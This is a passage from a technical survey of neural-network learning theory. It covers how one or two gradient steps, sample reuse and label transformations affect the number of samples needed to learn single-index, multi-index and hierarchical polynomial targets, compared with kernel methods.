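With tanh units, the centred ReLU target, N = d and n = 10d, the threshold is η ≈ 3.1. Below it, the leading singular vector has no overlap with w* in the limit.

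Even above the threshold, a small step doesn't let the model learn the nonlinear part of the target. Ba and colleagues proved that, for odd activation functions, ridge regression on the new features has the same test error as ridge regression on linear functions of the input plus independent noise, a property called Gaussian equivalence. The step still improves on random features if the target and the activation function both have a linear part, but the error cannot fall below the variance of the target's nonlinear part. The improvement also vanishes as N/d grows. Gaussian equivalence still holds after any fixed number of small steps, though their simulations suggest that it can fail with longer training.

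A large step shifts each unit's input by an amount comparable to the input itself. Suppose that β points exactly along w*, and write z = ⟨w*, x⟩. A unit that moved by κ in this direction receives κz plus a random number ξ from its initial weights. Averaging many such units gives the curve

E_ξ[σ(κz + ξ)],

which is a nonlinear function of z. If some κ makes this curve equal to g, the output layer can represent the target. This happens when the units and the target both use the error function erf, an S-shaped curve, because averaging erf(κz + ξ) over ξ gives erf(κz/√3). The right shift is then κ = √3, and since the aⱼ are random, some units receive roughly that shift for any constant in front of √N. Ba and colleagues proved that the test error in this case is of order d/n, whereas a rotationally invariant kernel with n of order d keeps the whole nonlinear part as error.

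Two tanh functions don't match exactly, but the trained features still beat the kernel bound when n/d is large enough. The general theorem bounds the test error by ten times the remaining mismatch, plus terms that shrink as n/d grows. It therefore proves an advantage only for activation functions that leave little mismatch with the target.

### Which nonlinear parts appear

*A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the range between the two step sizes. Expanding a unit's output in powers of its shift gives terms proportional to (ηaⱼ⟨β, x⟩)ᵏ. Since aⱼᵏ has order N^(−k/2), the k-th term of the whole layer has size ηᵏN^(−(k−1)/2) relative to the random features, so it stands out once η exceeds N^((k−1)/(2k)).

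| Step size η | At N = 1,000, without constants | Powers of ⟨β, x⟩ that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to N^(1/4) | 1 to 5.6 | First |
| N^(1/4) to N^(1/3) | 5.6 to 10 | First and second |
| N^(1/3) to N^(3/8) | 10 to 13 | First to third |
| Approaching N^(1/2) | Approaching 32 | More and more, without limit |

Each power adds one spike to the matrix that lists the features of all samples. In the limit of large N, the test error stays constant between thresholds and drops at each threshold where the new power helps fit the target. Moniri and colleagues gave exact formulas for the first two drops. The second is proportional to c₁*⁴c₂*², where c₂* is the target's quadratic coefficient. It is therefore zero for a target with a quadratic part but no linear part, because β then carries no information about w*. They also simulated two targets with the same linear part and total variance, one with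 a quadratic part and the other with noise in its place. With 300 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the two test errors began to differ as the step size passed the second threshold.

When η is of order √N, no finite list of powers describes the features. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) models the new weights as a random matrix plus one spike and derives the test error with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous. For a given value of ⟨β, x⟩, the features in this model are linear in all other directions, plus noise. The network can therefore learn a nonlinear function of ⟨β, x⟩ and a linear function of the other directions, with coefficients that may depend on ⟨β, x⟩.

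In their simulation, the units and the target were tanh functions, and the dimension and width were both 2,000. Without the gradient step, the learned function was close to a straight line along w*. After a step on 5,000 samples, it followed the tanh curve closely. The cosine formula gives an overlap of about 0.84 between β and w*.

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, proved these results for steps that use slightly more than order d samples. With n strictly proportional to d, they found that the rest of the weight matrix has some structure that the spike model leaves out. They also showed that a large step changes the shape of the features' whole spectrum, including its tail, in addition to adding isolated values. Other researchers had observed this change of shape in trained networks.

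The starting values of the output weights aⱼ also matter. If they are all equal, every unit shifts by the same amount, so the output layer has very few nonlinear curves of ⟨β, x⟩ to combine. Different starting values give it curves stretched by different amounts.

### Targets with several directions

With order d samples, one step finds a single direction even if the target depends on several. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, proved this and showed what it means for predictions. Compare the targets

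x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂x₃.

In both cases the step finds only x₁. For fixed x₁, the first target is linear in x₂, so a network with N of order d can learn it after one step. The product x₂x₃ isn't linear even when x₁ is fixed, and the network learns it no better after the step than with random features.

Further steps on fresh batches of order d samples can learn new directions one after another, much as online SGD does on staircase functions, if the target has a linear term in each new direction when the earlier ones are held fixed. For example, the linear part of x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂² points along u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. With v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the quadratic part equals 2uv, which is linear in v for any fixed u, so the second step finds v. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁² + x₂², the quadratic part is u² + v², which has no linear term in v, so no fixed number of such steps finds v.

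With more samples, one step can find several directions at once. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, first estimate the constant and linear parts of the labels and subtract them. The leading term of unit j's gradient is then proportional to

aⱼHwⱼ, with H = E[∇²f*(x)],

where f* is the target and H is its average matrix of second derivatives. If f* depends on only r directions, Hwⱼ lies in the space they span. Different random wⱼ give different vectors in that space, so the units spread over all r directions. Each vector has a length of about 1/√d, while the noise in the gradient has a length of about √(d/n). The signal exceeds the noise once n is above d².

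Their theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a polynomial target of degree p in r directions, and a matrix H of rank r. Up to logarithms and factors that depend on how evenly H covers the r directions, the network then learns the target from about

d²r + d·rᵖ

samples with about rᵖ hidden units. Kernel methods need order dᵖ samples. For a quartic in three directions of a 1,000-dimensional space, these counts are about 3 million and 10¹². If the output layer trains on fresh samples, the second term falls to rᵖ.

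The d² sample requirement comes from the method, because multiplying H by a random wⱼ weakens the signal by a factor of about √d but doesn't weaken the noise. Bruna and Hsu describe a classical method that estimates H from the samples and takes the estimate's leading eigenvectors. It needs only order d samples for a single direction.

Damian and colleagues tested the 2022 method on a target with its variance split equally between He₂ and He₄ of one direction. Even in ten dimensions, the trained network's error came close to the label noise level, while random features and the NTK learned only the quadratic half.

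### One step on the running example

The target He₃(⟨w*, x⟩) has neither a linear nor a quadratic part, so both versions of the step fail on it. Only the cubic term of the gradient contains w*. For a target of information exponent k, the first gradient term that contains the target's directions exceeds the noise at a random start only when n is above dᵏ, the same threshold as for gradient flow on a fixed dataset. Dandi and colleagues proved in 2023 that if n is smaller than dᵏ by a factor of any fixed power of d, the fraction of every unit's weight vector that lies in the relevant directions vanishes as d grows. They also proved that with order dᵏ samples and a suitably large step, this fraction stays above zero, provided that the activation function has a component of degree k.

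One step therefore needs order d³ samples for the running example, or 10⁹ at d = 1,000. A kernel method needs the same number, and online SGD needs a million. Online SGD needs fewer samples because each small gain in overlap strengthens the next gradient, whereas the single step computes every gradient at the random initialization. The single step can still take less time, because many machines can compute its 10⁹ terms in parallel, while online SGD must take its million steps in sequence.

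A network can learn the missing direction from a related task. Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that a first layer trained on about d²r samples of one target can be reused for another target that depends on the same directions. Only the output layer has to be retrained, which takes on the order of rᵖ samples regardless of the input dimension. In an experiment, they trained the first layer on a mixture of He₂ and He₃, then refitted the output layer on He₃ alone. When the first layer had been trained on at least d² samples, the number of He₃ samples needed to make progress didn't grow with d.

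### What a second step adds

Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, extended the analysis to two steps, again with n, d and N in proportion. They took steps of size η₁ = N^α₁ and η₂ = N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2. The first step shifts each unit's input by a multiple of ⟨β, x⟩, so σ′ in the second gradient depends on that shift. Expanding in its powers gives a series of new directions,

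βₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ᵏxᵢ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The k-th new direction stands out in the weights if η₂(η₁/√N)ᵏ is at least of order one. The number of new directions is therefore α₂/(1/2 − α₁), rounded down, as long as the activation function has components of high enough degree. If α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, there are no new directions, and two steps on the same batch have the same effect as one step of size η₁ + η₂.

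Whether these directions point towards w* depends on the data. In the running example, β is noise after the first step. On a fresh batch, ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ is then unrelated to the label, and Moniri and Hassani prove that no βₖ has any overlap with w* in the limit. On the same batch, sample i has itself contributed yᵢxᵢ/n to β. Since ‖xᵢ‖² is about d, the product ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ contains the term (d/n)yᵢ along with noise from the other samples. The average behind β₂ therefore contains yᵢ³xᵢ, and its inner product with w* is

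(d/n)² E[z·He₃(z)³] = 324 (d/n)².

The label has no linear part, but its cube does.

They simulated this case with 14,000 dimensions, 40,000 samples and 20,000 tanh units, using α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4, which allows two new directions. The second singular vector of the weight matrix aligned with w* when both steps used the same batch, but no singular vector did with fresh batches. Two steps on the same batch can thus make progress on the running example with a number of samples proportional to d, while one step needs d³. The theorem covers the alignment of the weights, not the test error after the output layer is refitted.

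### How close this is to ordinary training

The protocol resembles the start of ordinary training more than later training. Ba and colleagues chose it partly because experiments had shown that a network's tangent kernel changes fastest in the first few epochs. But they consider the small step size, which leaves the model linear, closer to common practice. In ordinary training many such steps accumulate, and the proof of Gaussian equivalence covers only a fixed number of them.

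Theorists usually fit the output layer on fresh samples because the new first-layer weights would otherwise depend on the data used in the ridge regression. Ba and colleagues compare this to pretraining on one dataset and fitting a predictor on another, where assuming fresh samples is natural. The assumption is not harmless for repeated steps on the first layer, because in the running example, whether the second step finds w* depends on it.

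Ordinary training updates both layers at once, which makes them depend on each other in ways that are hard to analyse. Damian and colleagues left this joint training as an open problem in 2022. Their procedure also departs from normal practice by subtracting the linear part of the labels, using weight decay to erase the initial weights in the first step, and then redrawing the offsets at random. Their theorem still proves that a single gradient can contain enough information to beat every rotationally invariant kernel on a large class of polynomials. The negative results are narrower, because a target that one step cannot learn from order d samples may need only a second step on the same data.

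## Reusing samples and the approach to the optimal count, 2023–2026

In the running example, two gradient steps on the same batch can turn the hidden weights towards w* with order d samples, while online SGD needs order d². Until 2024, many theorists took the online counts as a limit on all gradient training. Proofs that allow reuse have since lowered the count for this target from a million samples to about a thousand, up to constants and logarithms.

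### Why the online counts looked like a law

By 2023, smoothing the loss had reduced the number of samples online SGD needed to order d^(k/2) for a target of information exponent k above two, matching the lower bound for correlational statistical query algorithms. Gradient descent on squared error seemed to be such an algorithm, because the label enters the gradient only through products y·h(x). Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz conjectured in 2023 that repeated passes over the same samples could not reduce the number needed below d^(k/2) either.

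The lower bound, however, assumes that h does not depend on the labels of the samples in the average, which is true of fresh samples. On a second pass, the weights already depend on each example's label, so h(xᵢ) depends on yᵢ, and the product yᵢ·h(xᵢ) can contain yᵢ² or yᵢ³. Strictly speaking, the correlational model never covered gradient descent on a fixed dataset, as Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*.

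### Transforming the labels

Raising the label to a power can reveal a direction that is hidden in the label itself. In the running example, with z = ⟨w*, x⟩, the cube of the label has a linear part (the average of y³z is 324), so the average of y³x over many samples points along w*. The square helps less because it is an even function of z and so has no linear part, but it still lowers the information exponent from three to two, since the average of y²(z² − 1) is 36.

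A transformation of the label that suits the function needs fewer samples than a power. The label z³ − 3z lies between −2 and 2 when z does, and otherwise has the same sign as z. Let T(y) be 1 if y is above 2, −1 if y is below −2, and 0 otherwise. The average of T(y)z is 0.108, and the average of T(y)² is 0.046. With T(y) in place of y, the cosine formula for the estimator β gives an overlap of about 0.71 between w* and the average of T(y)x over 4,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions. The average of y³x needs about 110,000 samples for the same overlap, because a few extreme labels dominate it. Both counts are proportional to d.

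In 2020, Sitan Chen and Raghu Meka used a threshold on the labels in an algorithm that learns any polynomial of one hidden direction from about d samples. They designed the algorithm specifically for this problem, and few people expected ordinary gradient descent to do anything similar.

In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a general measure, the generative exponent k*. A target's generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation T(y) with finite variance can give. Equivalently, it is the lowest k ≥ 1 for which the average of Heₖ(z) given the label is nonzero for some labels. In the running example, a label of 18 can only come from z = 3, so the average of z given the label is not always zero and k* is 1. If g is even, z and −z produce the same label, so the average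 of z given the label is always zero and k* is at least 2.

For polynomials, k* is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise, whatever its degree. He₂₀ has information exponent 20 but generative exponent 2. If the label y is z multiplied by independent Gaussian noise, its average is zero for every input, so y is uncorrelated with every function of the input and the information exponent is infinite. But the average of y² is z², so the generative exponent is 2.

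Exponents above 2 require an exact cancellation. The standard example is g(z) = z²exp(−z²), with k* = 4. Every positive label except the maximum, at z² = 1, comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Given the label, the probability of each value is inversely proportional to its distance from 1, so z² − 1 averages exactly zero. If the function is changed to z²exp(−1.1z²), the average is no longer zero and the exponent drops to 2. Damian and colleagues prove that smooth functions exist with every value of k*. But in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) describe such targets as fine-tuned and unstable, with parities as the notable exception.

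### A second step on the same example

Lee and colleagues use a single unit σ(⟨w, x⟩) to illustrate how gradient descent transforms labels. The unit starts at w = 0 and is trained for two steps of size η on one example. Only the part of the gradient that contains the label matters here.

1. The first step moves the weights to w = ησ′(0)yx. In the running example yx averages to zero, so this step makes no progress towards w*.
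2. On the same example, the unit's input is now ησ′(0)‖x‖²y. Since ‖x‖² is about d, this is roughly cy, with c = ησ′(0)d.
3. The second step therefore moves the weights along yσ′(cy)x. The loss function has not changed, but the factor in front of x is now a nonlinear function of the label.
4. For small c, this factor is σ′(0)y + cσ″(0)y² + ½c²σ‴(0)y³ and so on. In the running example the first two terms have no average pull towards w*. The third has a pull of 162c²σ‴(0).

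If the second step used a fresh example x′ instead, the unit's input would be ησ′(0)y⟨x, x′⟩. This is unrelated to the new label y′, so the second gradient would contain y′ only to the first power.

The effect is large enough to matter only if the learning rate η is large enough. For c to be of order one, η must be of order 1/d. The best step size for online SGD on the running example is m/d, where m is the overlap. At a random start, this is about 32 times smaller than 1/d. With that step size, the cubic term, which is proportional to c², would be about a thousand times weaker, and repeating each example would add almost nothing.

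### Guarantees for networks

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) gave the first proof and refuted the conjecture in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. They keep the output weights fixed and run gradient descent on the hidden weights, using the same batch of n samples at every step, with n proportional to d. After the first step, the weights may have no overlap with w*, but the unit's input on each training example already depends on that example's label, an effect they call hidden progress.

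In their theorem, two steps are enough to find every direction with which some polynomial of the label correlates linearly. The theorem requires a suitable step size and a smooth activation function whose derivatives at zero are all nonzero. If no transformation of the label correlates linearly with any relevant direction, no fixed number of steps on order d samples finds a relevant direction. In simulations of He₃ with 5,000 dimensions, 15,000 samples and a single ReLU unit, reusing samples gave a clear overlap with w* after two steps, while fresh batches of the same size gave none. For He₄ neither method made progress, as the theorem predicts for an even target.

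When the target is an even function, the number of steps must grow with log d, because once a transformation has lowered the exponent to 2, the overlap grows exponentially from a small starting value. Lee and colleagues cover this case and also bound the test error, whereas Dandi and colleagues' main theorem covers only the overlap. Lee and colleagues' procedure takes two training steps on each fresh batch and later fits the output weights by ridge regression. For any polynomial of one hidden direction, it reaches a vanishing test error with a sample count of d times a power of log d and a width that grows only as a power of log d.

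The proof uses the fact that every polynomial target has some power with information exponent at most 2, or information exponent 1 if the target is not an even function. Each hidden unit has its own polynomial activation function with random coefficients, so that some units extract the right power. The method requires knowing the target's degree but not the target itself, and the constant in the sample count grows exponentially with the degree.

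Unlike plain gradient descent, the procedure also returns most of the way to the earlier weights after each pair of steps. The useful term is proportional to a high power of the step size, so smaller steps would weaken it faster than they weaken the error from rescaling w to length one. Moving only a fraction of the way to the new weights multiplies the useful term by that fraction and the rescaling error by the fraction's square.

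Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a more ordinary network, with 1,024 ReLU units, on the running example. After 16,384 steps of gradient descent on one fixed dataset, the network reached a low test error with a number of samples roughly proportional to d. Online SGD with batches of eight had not found the direction even with order d² samples.

Samples can be reused without a full second pass over the data. The method in *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) processes one fresh example at a time. It takes a provisional step, computes the gradient on the same example at the provisional weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Some existing optimizers, such as extragradient methods, work this way. For polynomial targets that depend on one or several directions, the *Repetita Iuvant* method achieves weak recovery from order d log²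 d samples, or order d if no symmetry hides the direction. A training procedure can also transform the labels explicitly and use each sample once, as in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), where a larger network learns from a smaller one's outputs.

In the running example, these results imply that training a network takes on the order of d samples, while rotationally invariant kernels still need on the order of d³. At d = 1,000, the ratio of the kernel count to the network count is a million, compared with a thousand when the network is trained with online SGD.

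### Three counts for the same target

With unlimited computation, the number of samples needed depends only on how many unknowns the target has. Bruna and Hsu describe the standard estimator, which searches a fine grid of possible hidden subspaces for the one that makes the data most likely. It needs about dr/ε² samples for r directions and an error of ε, but the grid has exponentially many points.

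The generative exponent k* determines how many samples fast algorithms need. Damian and colleagues prove that any statistical query algorithm with polynomially many queries needs order d^(k*/2) samples when k* is at least 2, under the usual conversion of accuracy into sample size. The same lower bound holds for low-degree polynomials of the data, another common stand-in for fast algorithms. Damian and colleagues also give a method that reaches this bound. For k* = 4, the method applies the best label transformation, builds from the samples a d × d matrix whose average is a multiple of w*w*ᵀ, takes the leading eigenvector, and refines this estimate on further samples.

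Network training at first needed more samples than this method. Lee and colleagues' procedure needs order d^(k*−1) samples for k* above 2, because reusing samples transforms the labels but does not remove the slow start of online SGD. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026, first published in 2025) matched the method's sample count by combining transformed labels with random perturbations of the weights, which strengthen the early signal in the same way as smoothing the loss. The resulting algorithm trains a two-layer network from order d^(k*/2) samples, or d if that is larger, up to logarithmic factors. In the paper's simulation with z²exp(−z²), the number of samples needed for a given overlap grew roughly as d².

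| Target g(z) | k* | Unlimited computation | Best known fast algorithms | Proved for network training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z (running example) | 1 | d | d | d |
| He₄(z) | 2 | d | d | d |
| z²exp(−z²) | 4 | d | d² | d² |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Only the last target in it still has a gap between the number of samples that suffices in principle and the number fast algorithms use. At d = 1,000, these are 1,000 and a million. In general, every target with k* above 2 has such a gap. If w* has only s nonzero entries, with s well below √d, Chen and colleagues reduce the count to order s^k*, or about 10,000 samples when s = 10 and k* = 4.

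The lower bounds for fast algorithms cover only certain classes of algorithm, so they are evidence of hardness, not proof. Lattice reduction, a technique from number theory, beats them for some periodic functions when the labels contain no noise. The results in the network column assume that the layers are trained one after the other, and some also assume activation functions chosen to suit the proof. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) studies a less specialized procedure, in which an infinitely wide network trains on all its samples at every step with added noise. For one hidden direction and a matching activation function, the network's error falls like d/n up to logarithms, but this result is for the limit of very long training.

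Parities of three or more uniformly random bits keep their gap because transforming the label does not help. A parity y is always +1 or −1, so any function of it has the form a + by, and the generative exponent of a parity of k bits is still k. The product of three Gaussian numbers is much easier to learn because the size of the label carries information. The square of the product has a quadratic part in each of the three variables, which gives an exponent of 2.

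### Several directions at once

With several hidden directions, a network has to find all of them, and the strong ones can keep it from learning the weak ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, first posted in November 2025, that a two-layer network can learn a polynomial of r directions to vanishing test error from nearly d samples in nearly d² time, where "nearly" allows an extra factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of d.

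Near initialization, each gradient step multiplies a unit's weight vector by approximately I + ηaΣ, where a is the unit's output weight and

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Here ℓᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i at a prediction of zero, up to sign. The hidden directions have larger eigenvalues in this matrix than the noise from finite sampling, so repeated steps act like power iteration, the standard method for finding leading eigenvectors. If training of the first layer stops too early, each weight vector is still mostly noise. If it goes on too long, all units line up with the strongest direction and the network loses the others. The proof therefore stops this training after an intermediate number of steps, which grows with d.

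Small learning rates also do harm here. With tiny steps, a direction with eigenvalue λ grows like exp(ηaλt) after t steps. By the time a direction with eigenvalue 1 has grown by a factor of √d, or about 32 when d = 1,000, one with eigenvalue 1/2 has grown by only d^(1/4), or about 5.6, and the gap widens as d increases. With larger steps, each step multiplies a component by about ηaλ. Few steps are needed, and the weaker direction falls behind by only a factor of two per step.

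In this analysis, the loss function transforms the labels through ℓᵢ. The main assumption is that Σ, averaged over the data, has r nonzero eigenvalues of the same sign. This fails in the running example with squared error, where ℓᵢ is proportional to yᵢ, and with the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors and makes ℓᵢ a clipped version of yᵢ. In both cases ℓᵢ is an odd function of z, so the average of Σ is zero. A loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently would avoid this cancellation. Zhang and colleagues also exclude targets in which some directions can be detected only after the network has learned others, and they do not know whether their result extends to these targets.

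### Thresholds with exact constants

A sample count of "order d" leaves out the constant, which can be large. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, calculate this constant for two-layer networks trained by gradient descent on a fixed dataset, with n/d fixed as both grow. If the label, after some transformation, correlates linearly with the hidden direction, as in the running example, any ratio n/d above zero gives some overlap with that direction. Targets that are even functions have a threshold ratio, below which fast algorithms are thought to achieve no overlap.

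For y = z² without noise, known as phase retrieval, the best algorithms need more than d/2 samples. A single unit with the GeLU activation (a smooth relative of the ReLU) and Huber loss needs about 6d. At d = 1,000, the unit needs about 6,000 samples, while the best algorithms need just over 500. In simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions, the success rate rose steeply near the predicted number of samples. Starting from the best spectral estimate instead of random weights cut the number of samples needed to about a fifth.

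The calculation follows training through two phases. In the first, the gradient is large and the network learns whatever directions a fixed number of steps can find. In the second, the gradient is small and further progress depends on the curvature of the loss. If n/d is above the threshold, the matrix of second derivatives has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly along the hidden direction, and the weights can escape along it. This matrix weights each example by a function of its label, as a spectral method would. The loss and activation function determine the weighting, which is not the best one, so the network needs more samples than the best algorithm.

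The escape is slow near the threshold and can look like grokking, in which test error falls long after a network has fitted its training data. In a run with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 samples per dimension, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its starting value. Later the unit turned towards the hidden direction, and the gap between the two losses closed. Montanari and Wang prove where the negative eigenvalue appears after any fixed number of steps. The simulations support, but do not prove, the hypothesis that gradient descent succeeds above this point and not below it, over the longer time that escape requires.

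### The cost of noise

Noise can open a gap even for targets with a generative exponent of 2. Defilippis and colleagues consider labels of the form

y = √λ g(z) + ξ,

where g is even, ξ is standard Gaussian noise, and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. They define the noise sensitivity exponent β* as the lowest power β for which the average of g(z)^β(z² − 1) is not zero. With unlimited computation, order d/λ samples are enough for some overlap with the hidden direction when λ is small. The best algorithm in a broad class of iterative methods needs order d/λ^β*.

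The reason is that a power of a noisy label contains little signal. The β-th power of y contains g(z)^β multiplied by only λ^(β/2), while its noise remains of order one. Detecting a signal of size s against this noise takes about 1/s² samples per dimension, which is λ^(−β). For z², the exponent β* is 1, and there is no gap in the growth rate. For He₄ it is 2, because the label has no quadratic part but its square does. With λ = 0.01 and d = 1,000, the formulas for He₄ give 100,000 samples for unlimited computation and ten million for the fast algorithm, ignoring constants. Defilippis and colleagues checked that no polynomial of degree below 20 has an exponent above 2.

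The same exponent, β*, appears without label noise when a target has many hidden directions. In a committee machine, the label is the sum of p units with the same activation function and different weight vectors, divided by √p. To a learner trying to identify one unit, the other p − 1 act as noise, so 1/p takes the place of λ. A learner with unlimited computation needs order pd samples to separate the units. For even activation functions, the best known fast methods need order p^β*·d. For 100 units with activation He₄, that is about 100 times as many samples as with unlimited computation.

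## Deeper networks and targets built from many features, 2020–2026

In the previous sections, the label depended on a few directions in the input, which a network with one hidden layer can find. Labels can also depend on a quantity that is nonlinear in the input. A network with more layers can learn that quantity first and then learn how the label depends on it, while a kernel method has to fit the whole function at once.

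### Functions of a quadratic feature

A hierarchical target is a simple function g of a feature that is itself a polynomial in the input. The standard example uses a quadratic feature:

y = g(xᵀAx), with xᵀAx = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where A is an unknown symmetric d × d matrix. For instance, xᵀAx could be the squared length of the input in one half of the input space minus its squared length in the other half.

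If g is a polynomial of degree p, the label is a polynomial of degree 2p in x. A rotationally invariant kernel learns by degree in x, so it needs order d^(2p) samples. It doesn't use the fact that all the high-degree terms come from one quadratic function, which has only about d²/2 unknown coefficients, or 500,000 at d = 1,000. Once that function is learned, only a function of one variable is left to fit. If A has full rank, the label depends on all d directions, so the guarantees for two-layer networks on multi-index models don't apply.

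Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a network with two hidden layers can learn the feature first. The first hidden layer has random, frozen weights and turns x into a list of random features φ(x). The second has units σ(⟨wⱼ, φ(x)⟩ + bⱼ), whose weights wⱼ start at zero and take one gradient step. Gradient descent then fits the output weights on fresh samples. The single step finds the feature as follows:

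1. Every wⱼ moves along the average of yφ(x). On a new input x′, each unit therefore receives a multiple of (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢK(xᵢ, x′), where K is the kernel of the random features.
2. For large n, this average equals the target with each part multiplied by its kernel eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is of order 1/d² for the quadratic part and at most 1/d⁴ for the part of degree four, so the quadratic part dominates.
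3. If no small group of eigenvalues dominates A, xᵀAx behaves like a Gaussian variable z in high dimensions, and the quadratic part of the target is close to E[g′(z)]·xᵀAx. The units receive the right feature even though the learner doesn't know g.
4. The signal has size 1/d² and the sampling error is about 1/√n, so n must be at least of order d⁴.

Kernel regression with the same K divides by its eigenvalues, whereas the gradient step multiplies by them, so only the regression has to resolve the parts with the smallest eigenvalues.

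The d⁴ sample count holds for any fixed degree p, provided E[g′(z)] is not zero. He₃ fails this condition, just as the running example gives the first gradient of a two-layer network no signal. Nichani and colleagues also prove that when g is the ReLU and A is suitably chosen, a two-layer network needs width or weights larger than any power of d to match the three-layer guarantee. That guarantee is informative only in very high dimensions, because one term in its error bound scales as d^(−1/6). If the constant is one, this term is still 0.32 at d = 1,000, nearly half of the target's variance.

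### Several quadratic features

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features*, extended the result to r quadratic features z₁, …, z_r, with r much smaller than d. The label is g(z₁, …, z_r), and p is now the degree of g in these r variables. For fixed r, the network needs order d⁴ samples whatever p is.

For p = 4, one such target is the sum of He₂(zᵢ) + He₄(zᵢ) over all features, which has degree eight in x. The table compares it with lower-degree targets at d = 1,000, omitting constants.

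| Degree p of g | Degree in x | Kernel methods, d^(2p) | Three-layer network, d⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 3 | 6 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹² |
| 4 | 8 | 10²⁴ | 10¹² |

The theorem gives no advantage at p = 2 and an advantage of d⁴ at p = 4. The proof follows the one-step analysis of multi-index models by Damian and colleagues (2022). Their sample count of d² becomes d⁴ because a quadratic feature has about d² coefficients, while a direction has d. The second-layer weights start at small random values so that different units learn different features. The target must have almost no quadratic part in x, since that part would pull all the units towards a single combination of the features. After training, the network can learn another function of the same features from a number of samples that doesn't depend on d.

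At d = 1,000, d⁴ is a trillion samples, far more than the number of unknowns. Fu and colleagues argue that d⁴ is close to the best possible only for methods that learn their features in one gradient step. They cite a theorem by Zihao Wang, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee showing that order dᵏ samples are enough for many targets with a single feature of degree k. For a quadratic feature at d = 1,000, that is a million samples.

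### What the frozen first layer hides

Both proofs keep the first layer random, so it treats all directions of input space alike. The theorems therefore assume features that spread over many directions. This excludes, for example, a quadratic function of ten directions in a 1,000-dimensional input, where a trained first layer could help most by reducing the problem to ten dimensions. The random layer must also be very wide, with on the order of d⁴ units for one feature and d⁶ for several. Nichani and colleagues left the joint training of both hidden layers as an open problem.

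Freezing also rules out any correction of the lower layers by the higher ones. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, illustrate this effect with the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

Ideally, the lower layers would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ and the next layer would use it to build the squared term. But lower layers trained alone fit the best degree-four approximation to the whole target, which the squared term influences. They might learn (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which wrongly mixes x₃ into the feature. If they are then frozen, every later layer builds on the wrong feature. If they keep training while the next layer learns the squared term, that term no longer contributes to the remaining error, and the lower layers move back towards x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴.

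Their theorem concerns targets made of L layers of quadratic functions, with total degree 2^L. A variant of SGD adds the layers one at a time, keeps training the earlier ones, and learns the target from a number of samples polynomial in d. Any kernel method needs at least order d^(2^(L−1)) samples, even if every layer of the target has only one unit. For L = 4 this bound is d⁸, and if L grows with d, it exceeds every fixed power of d.

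The theorem requires each layer of the target to contribute much less to the label than the layer below it, so that the lower layers learn their features nearly correctly before the higher ones matter. It also requires L to grow more slowly than log log d, which is below 2 at d = 1,000 and below 4 even at d = 10²⁰. The theorem therefore establishes the separation only in the limit of extremely large d. Allen-Zhu and Li don't specify the power of d that their network needs.

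Their experiments measure how much freezing layers hurts performance on ordinary data. They trained the first nine convolutional layers of a wide 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then froze some of these layers and trained the rest of the network.

| Layers frozen in the second stage | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 69.8% |
| 1 to 7 | 72.3% |
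| 1 to 5 | 76.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.6% |
| 1 only | 79.9% |
| None | 79.3% |

Freezing the first layer did not hurt performance, but freezing nine layers lowered it by almost ten points. The corrections were small, since the weights before and after them had an average correlation above 0.9. But the frozen layers had already been trained on the labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how much performance drops when a layer is left at random weights.

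### Deeper hierarchies

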